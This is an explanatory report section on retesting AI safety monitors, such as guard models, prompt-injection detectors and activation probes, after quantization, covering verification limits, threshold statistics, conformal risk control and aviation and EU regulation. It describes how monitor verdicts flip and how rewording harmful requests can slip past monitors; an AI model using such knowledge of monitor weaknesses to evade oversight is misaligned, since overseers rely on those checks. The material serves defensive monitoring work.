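Henzinger and colleagues simplified the constraints by removing conditions that could never occur. On a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, their tool settled all 99 cases at the smallest radius and 56% of the cases at a radius four times as large. The earlier method settled 93% at the smallest radius and 1% at the larger one.

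A proof about a network's integer arithmetic still depends on the processor that runs it. Giacobbe and colleagues assume that every intermediate sum has enough bits. The saturation that degraded the prompt-injection detector on older x86 processors violates that assumption, so a proof about the detector could have failed on those processors even if it held on others. These proof methods also don't cover weight-only formats such as GPTQ and AWQ, where most of the calculation is still in floating point.

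### What a designer can claim today

The sizes that these methods reach depend strongly on the arithmetic they cover.

| Method | Arithmetic covered | Network sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers for exact real numbers | none that a chip uses | more than a million neurons |
| Murray's certifier | fp32 and double precision | about 0.2 to 4 million parameters |
| Program verifiers tested by Manino and colleagues | floating-point C code | up to 170,000 parameters, mostly without a verdict |
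| Henzinger and colleagues | 6-bit integers | 52,650 parameters |
| QVIP | 4-bit to 10-bit integers | 858 to 894 neurons |

If a small monitor is a plain ReLU network that runs in standard fp32, Murray's theory supports a claim such as "no input within distance 0.3 of this one gets a different verdict, whatever the order of addition". The output layer can subtract the monitor's threshold as a constant, so that the alarm depends on which of two outputs is larger. For an integer network with fewer than about a thousand neurons, a solver may be able to prove the same claim exactly. The claim should name the number format, the radius and the hardware assumptions. A different format, or a chip with undocumented rounding, requires a new proof.

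No comparable claim is possible for a large language model, whether it serves as a guard model or monitors itself by refusing requests. Lipschitz certificates exist for networks with a billion parameters, but according to Murray, such methods assume exact arithmetic. Language models usually run in bf16 or fp16, where worst-case bounds prove nothing even for small networks. They also use operations that Murray's theory doesn't yet cover, such as smooth activation functions and connections that skip layers. Small changes to the input also poorly represent the main threat, since someone can completely reword a harmful request without changing its meaning. The available evidence for these monitors is therefore statistical and comes from measured flips, recall and false-positive rates.

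A linear activation probe allows a limited claim about part of such a system. The Lipschitz constant of its score is simply the length of its weight vector w, so the verdict can't change unless the activations move by at least

|score − threshold| / length of w

A designer can calculate this distance for every input and compare it with how far the activations moved in tests of the converted model. If the distance is 3 and the largest movement in the tests was 1, none of the tested changes could have flipped that verdict. The distance formula is proven for the probe, but the largest movement is only measured, and the activations could move further on a new input.

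## How should a monitor be retested and its threshold reset after conversion?

A team should test a converted monitor as if it were new, on the hardware and software that will run it, and choose the threshold from scores that this version produced. The old version remains useful as a reference, because running the same inputs through both shows which verdicts changed. The work goes in this order:

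1. Record the exact configuration. This includes the weights file, the quantization settings, the tokenizer and chat template, the runtime (the program that runs the model), the chip, the batch settings, the format of any key-value cache, and the rule that turns an output into a verdict.
2. Run the same inputs through the old and new versions and save every score as well as every verdict. Run the old version twice, because batching alone can flip some verdicts.
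3. Count the flips in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless inputs. Count NaN scores and unreadable outputs as failures of their own.
4. Inspect the inputs whose scores were close to the threshold, and also every flip that was not close.
5. Choose a new threshold using inputs scored by the new version in its final configuration.
6. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on inputs that nobody used for quantizing the model or choosing the threshold.

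A flip far from the threshold deserves more attention than one close to it. Kiselev found that mild rounding mostly flips inputs with small margins. If a conversion with only mild rounding flips inputs that the old version scored far from the threshold, the cause is more likely to be a wrong chat template, saturation or a badly chosen activation range than the rounding.

Any change to the recorded configuration, such as a runtime update, requires another comparison. A saved set of inputs and scores makes the comparison easy. If the scores match bit for bit, the update has changed nothing on those inputs.

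### How many examples a threshold needs

A false-positive rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance. If the true rate is p, the number of independent harmless examples needed to measure it to within d, 95% of the time, is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 examples. The same formula gives the number of harmful examples needed to estimate recall.

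| Quantity | Precision wanted (points) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1% | ±0.2 | 9,500 harmless |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | ±0.02 | 96,000 harmless |
| Recall of 90% | ±2 | 860 harmful |
| Recall of 90% | ±1 | 3,500 harmful |

A threshold chosen from a small sample is just as uncertain. If a team sets the threshold to flag 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 95 flags among 9,500 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. A team that must stay at or below 1% can choose a threshold that flags at most 78 of the 9,500, and can then be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%.

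If nearly all of a service's traffic is harmless, people can measure the false positive rate by checking only the 95 or so inputs that the monitor flags. The harmful inputs it misses are too few to affect the estimate much. Measuring recall takes more work, because harmful inputs are rare in ordinary traffic and the team has to collect or write them.

The formula also assumes that the examples resemble future inputs. Cho and colleagues set a false-alarm rate on one dataset, but it did not hold on another. To estimate the rate for Korean prompts, a team needs enough Korean examples, no matter how many English ones it has.

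### Testing whether recall really fell

Suppose a team runs 1,000 harmful prompts through both versions of a monitor. These figures are invented:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 880 | 24 |
| Old version misses | 8 | 88 |

Recall fell from 90.4% to 88.8%. To see whether chance could explain the drop, the team uses McNemar's test, which is based only on the prompts where the two versions disagree. There are 32 of these. The original version caught 24 that the converted version missed, and the converted version caught the other 8. If the conversion had no overall effect on recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 0.7%. The drop is therefore probably real.

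If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two recall figures as coming from separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference would not be statistically significant, because one this large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Much of the variation between separate sets comes from some prompts being harder than others, and using the same prompts removes it.

When two runs differ on only a few problems, a large difference in their scores can be luck. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit model on 100 mathematics problems with and without a monitor that could interrupt and redirect it. The monitor raised accuracy from 63% to 69%, correcting ten answers and spoiling four. If the monitor had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 18% of the time, so they don't claim an improvement.

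Recall may have fallen even if a test finds no significant drop, so it's better to decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.5 to 2.7 points, so a team with a limit of 2 points could not yet approve the conversion.

McNemar's test also cannot detect flips that balance, so the team should report the number of flips alongside it.

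### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a stated limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested one version on three language models in bf16, int8 and int4. The models answered multiple-choice science questions and could decline when they were unsure. This setup resembles a monitor that classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to a person.

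The team wanted at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. It used half of the 1,172 questions to try 100 thresholds for the model's confidence. For each threshold, it calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for the size of the sample. It then kept the most permissive threshold whose upper limit was no more than 10%.

If future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, at least 95 of every 100 calibrations should give a threshold whose true error rate, averaged over all answered questions, is 10% or less. This guarantee does not cover any particular kind of question on its own, or people who are trying to fool the system.

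The team recalibrated each model at each precision and repeated the experiment with 500 random splits of the questions.

| Model | Questions answered, bf16 → int8 → int4 | Answers that were wrong | Splits with more than 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 81.3% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 7.0% → 6.9% | 11% → 8% → 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 70.2% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.8% → 6.5% | 9% → 11% → 8% |
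| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 20.7% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 4.5% → 2.5% | 9% → 11% → 15% |

The average error rate stayed below the 10% limit at every precision, but 8% to 15% of the splits exceeded it, more than the 5% the guarantee allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the method already allows for sample size. The way they checked the guarantee probably explains much of the excess. Each test half had only 586 questions, so its error rate could exceed 10% by luck even if the true rate was lower. By a rough calculation, this alone could produce violations in up to about 11% of splits. Keeping the most permissive of 100 thresholds also favours those that passed by luck. Quantization is not the main cause, since the bf16 models had similar violation rates.

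Quantization did reduce the number of questions the models could answer. Gemma's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points between bf16 and int4, but the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to 6%. A monitor that answered so rarely would pass nearly every case to a person, so the guarantee would still hold but the monitor would be almost useless.

This experiment doesn't show how the int4 models would have performed with their bf16 thresholds. In a related test, the team changed the prompt instead of the precision. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, 20.3% of its answers were wrong at the old threshold, twice the limit. Recalibration reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Salem and colleagues recommend recalibrating from scratch whenever the precision changes.

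A change in the mix of inputs can also break the guarantee. The team calibrated Qwen3-4B on equal parts easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced that share to 0%, but also reduced the number of answers.

Small samples limit the method as well. Even with no errors, a team needs at least 29 answered examples to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299.

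### An alarm that sounded on almost every answer

Ettifouri's monitor shows how much the calibration data matter. It watches a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for signs that its text is going wrong. Each token gets a score a between 0 and 1, based mainly on how much the recent text repeats itself and partly on sudden rises in the model's uncertainty. The monitor keeps a running total:

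new total = max(0, old total + log(1 + λ × (a − baseline)))

The constant λ sets how strongly each token counts. The total rises while scores are above the baseline and falls while they are below it. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a fixed limit.

Ettifouri and colleagues first set the baseline at 0.15, but the average score on healthy fp16 text was 0.23. The total therefore tended to rise even on healthy text, and the alarm sounded on 93% to 95% of all outputs. If λ is 0.1, for example, each healthy token adds about 0.008 on average, so 1,000 tokens add about 8. This is well above the limit for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, which is ln 20, or about 3, so almost any long answer would set off the alarm.

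They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of the healthy scores. On the 4-bit model, the monitor caught 46% of the failed outputs, and 61% of its alarms were correct, compared with 38% if it had flagged outputs at random. But it still raised a false alarm on about 20% of healthy outputs, four times the nominal rate.

The 5% figure comes from a theorem that holds only if the expected score at every token stays at or below the baseline, whatever text came before. Real scores break this condition because text that has just repeated itself is likely to do so again. Stopping the total from falling below zero also breaks the theorem's conditions. The baseline came from fp16 outputs rather than the 4-bit model's, and the team did not strictly separate calibration outputs from evaluation outputs.

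The team could also set the limit more directly, without the theorem. They could run the deployed 4-bit model on many problems, record the highest total that each healthy output reaches, and choose the limit that 5% of those totals exceed. This method measures the false alarm rate per output, which is what a user experiences, and it works even if the token scores depend on one another.

### When no threshold works

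Resetting the threshold can't correct errors that conversion introduces in how the monitor ranks inputs. To check whether the ranking is still good enough, a team can set the threshold to give the highest false-positive rate it can accept, then measure recall. Suppose it needs at least 90% recall with at most 1% false positives. If the converted monitor catches only 70% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, no threshold meets both requirements. The team then has to change how the monitor scores inputs or leave it unquantized. Realignment may also restore an activation probe's performance.

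Some scores are unsuitable at any precision. Ettifouri and colleagues rejected an obvious candidate, the sum of log p and the entropy H, where p is the probability of the token the model generated and H is the average of −log p over all the tokens it could have generated. The two terms cancel on average, whether or not the text makes sense. When a model repeats itself confidently, p is close to 1 and H is close to 0, so the score stays near zero, as it does on average for healthy text. In simulated text, a monitor based on this score raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops.

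### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has guidance that covers most of this procedure. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA asks developers to:

- set tolerances for differences between the outputs of the trained model and the converted one
- identify every conversion and optimisation made after training, and validate its effect on the model's behaviour
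- verify that these changes have preserved the properties the model is supposed to have
- assess differences between the training and target platforms, unless they verify all of the model's properties on the target itself
- run the converted model on the test data and explain any change in the results

If a developer moves an approved model to a new platform, all of these steps apply again, but the developer does not have to collect new data or repeat the training.

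The paper lists fixed-point arithmetic and the Winograd algorithm among the optimisations that developers may use after training, if the effects stay within the tolerances. Winograd was also the implementation most vulnerable to Jia and Rinard's attack on verified networks, so the choice of tolerance matters. A tolerance on a monitor's scores protects a verdict only if it is smaller than the input's margin, so developers would do well to limit the number of flipped verdicts too.

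This is guidance, and the rules that may follow are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA (2026) published a new version of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. In September, an EASA conference paper (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

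The industry is also drafting its own standard, which the engineering society SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

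The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and it will exclude the most safety-critical functions. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software, which is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". If the final text keeps that principle, developers will presumably have to qualify the quantized file that runs on the aircraft, rather than rely only on the original model's test results.

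### What the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require

Neither law appears to require a separate test of every quantized version. The AI Act comes closest. If a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system after putting it on the market, the system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, under which a change is substantial if it was not planned for in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

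Quantizing a high-risk system could therefore require a new assessment if the provider had not planned the change and it left the system less accurate or robust than the Act requires. A provider that describes the quantized version in its first assessment would not need a second one, but would need evidence about that version. The Act's recitals give changes of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

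These duties were not yet in force in May 2026. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still consulting on which systems count as high-risk.

Separate obligations for general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study to help the Commission decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one, though the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. They list quantization among the changes that affect a model's behaviour. They exclude a change of chip or batch size if the outputs stay identical, but in bf16 the outputs often differ.

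Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways to measure a change in behaviour. One uses broad profiles of what each model can do, and the other compares the models' answers question by question. They prefer the profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model counts as new. Comparing answers is more useful for a monitor, because it reveals verdict flips. They leave policymakers to decide how much change is too much.

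California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). None of these duties specifies the precision at which a developer must test a model.

### Naming the deployed version, and the cost of testing it

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that every safety evaluation should state the configuration it tested. A developer may evaluate a model at full precision and then release a much smaller version, so the published results may describe a model that users never encounter. Labels such as "4-bit" are not precise enough, because in the cases Ferrara examined they understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

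Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also tested several quantized models for bias in eight languages. The models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes. Ferrara therefore wants evaluations to include long answers in several languages.

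This is good evidence that short tests can miss a problem, but weaker evidence that quantization causes it. The share of answers with stereotypes stayed between 24% and 27% across compression levels, and Ferrara acknowledges that whether bias appears to rise with compression depends on which judge model scores the answers. The small models that lost most of their refusals at 4 bits are a stronger reason to name the configuration.

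The main objection to retesting is how much work it takes. Stating the configuration takes one line in a report, and Ferrara calls it a "small, cheap, and specific ask". But a line showing that nobody tested the deployed version helps only if someone then tests it. One set of weights can produce dozens of versions that differ in format, program and chip. Kadadekar's study of 51 combinations of model and format involved more than 61,000 answers. A developer that publishes its weights also can't test every version that other people make, so whoever deploys a version has to do much of the testing.

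Quick screening tests can reduce this work. The check on the wording of refusals is one example, and *Predict Before You Deploy* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests another, called PreDE, on models that control robots. PreDE gives the same recorded observations to the original and quantized models and measures how far their actions differ. Full tests of only a few quantized versions are needed to find the largest difference that proved harmless and the smallest that proved harmful. PreDE accepts a new version if its difference is at or below the first limit and rejects it if the difference is at or above the second. Anything in between gets a full test.

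PreDE made 21 decisions on 28 new versions of two models, and full tests confirmed all of them. Each model needed its own limit, because the first tolerated a difference of 0.022 while the second had already deteriorated at 0.009. The difference also had to be measured, because the number of bits did not determine how well a version worked. A 3-bit version of the first model succeeded at 97% of its tasks when small groups of weights shared a scale, but at only 20% when whole channels did.

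A team with many candidate versions of a monitor could screen them the same way, by comparing their scores on unlabelled inputs, and save the labelled tests for the version it means to deploy and any doubtful ones. A doubtful version may be much worse, as one of the seven that PreDE left undecided had lost 33 percentage points.
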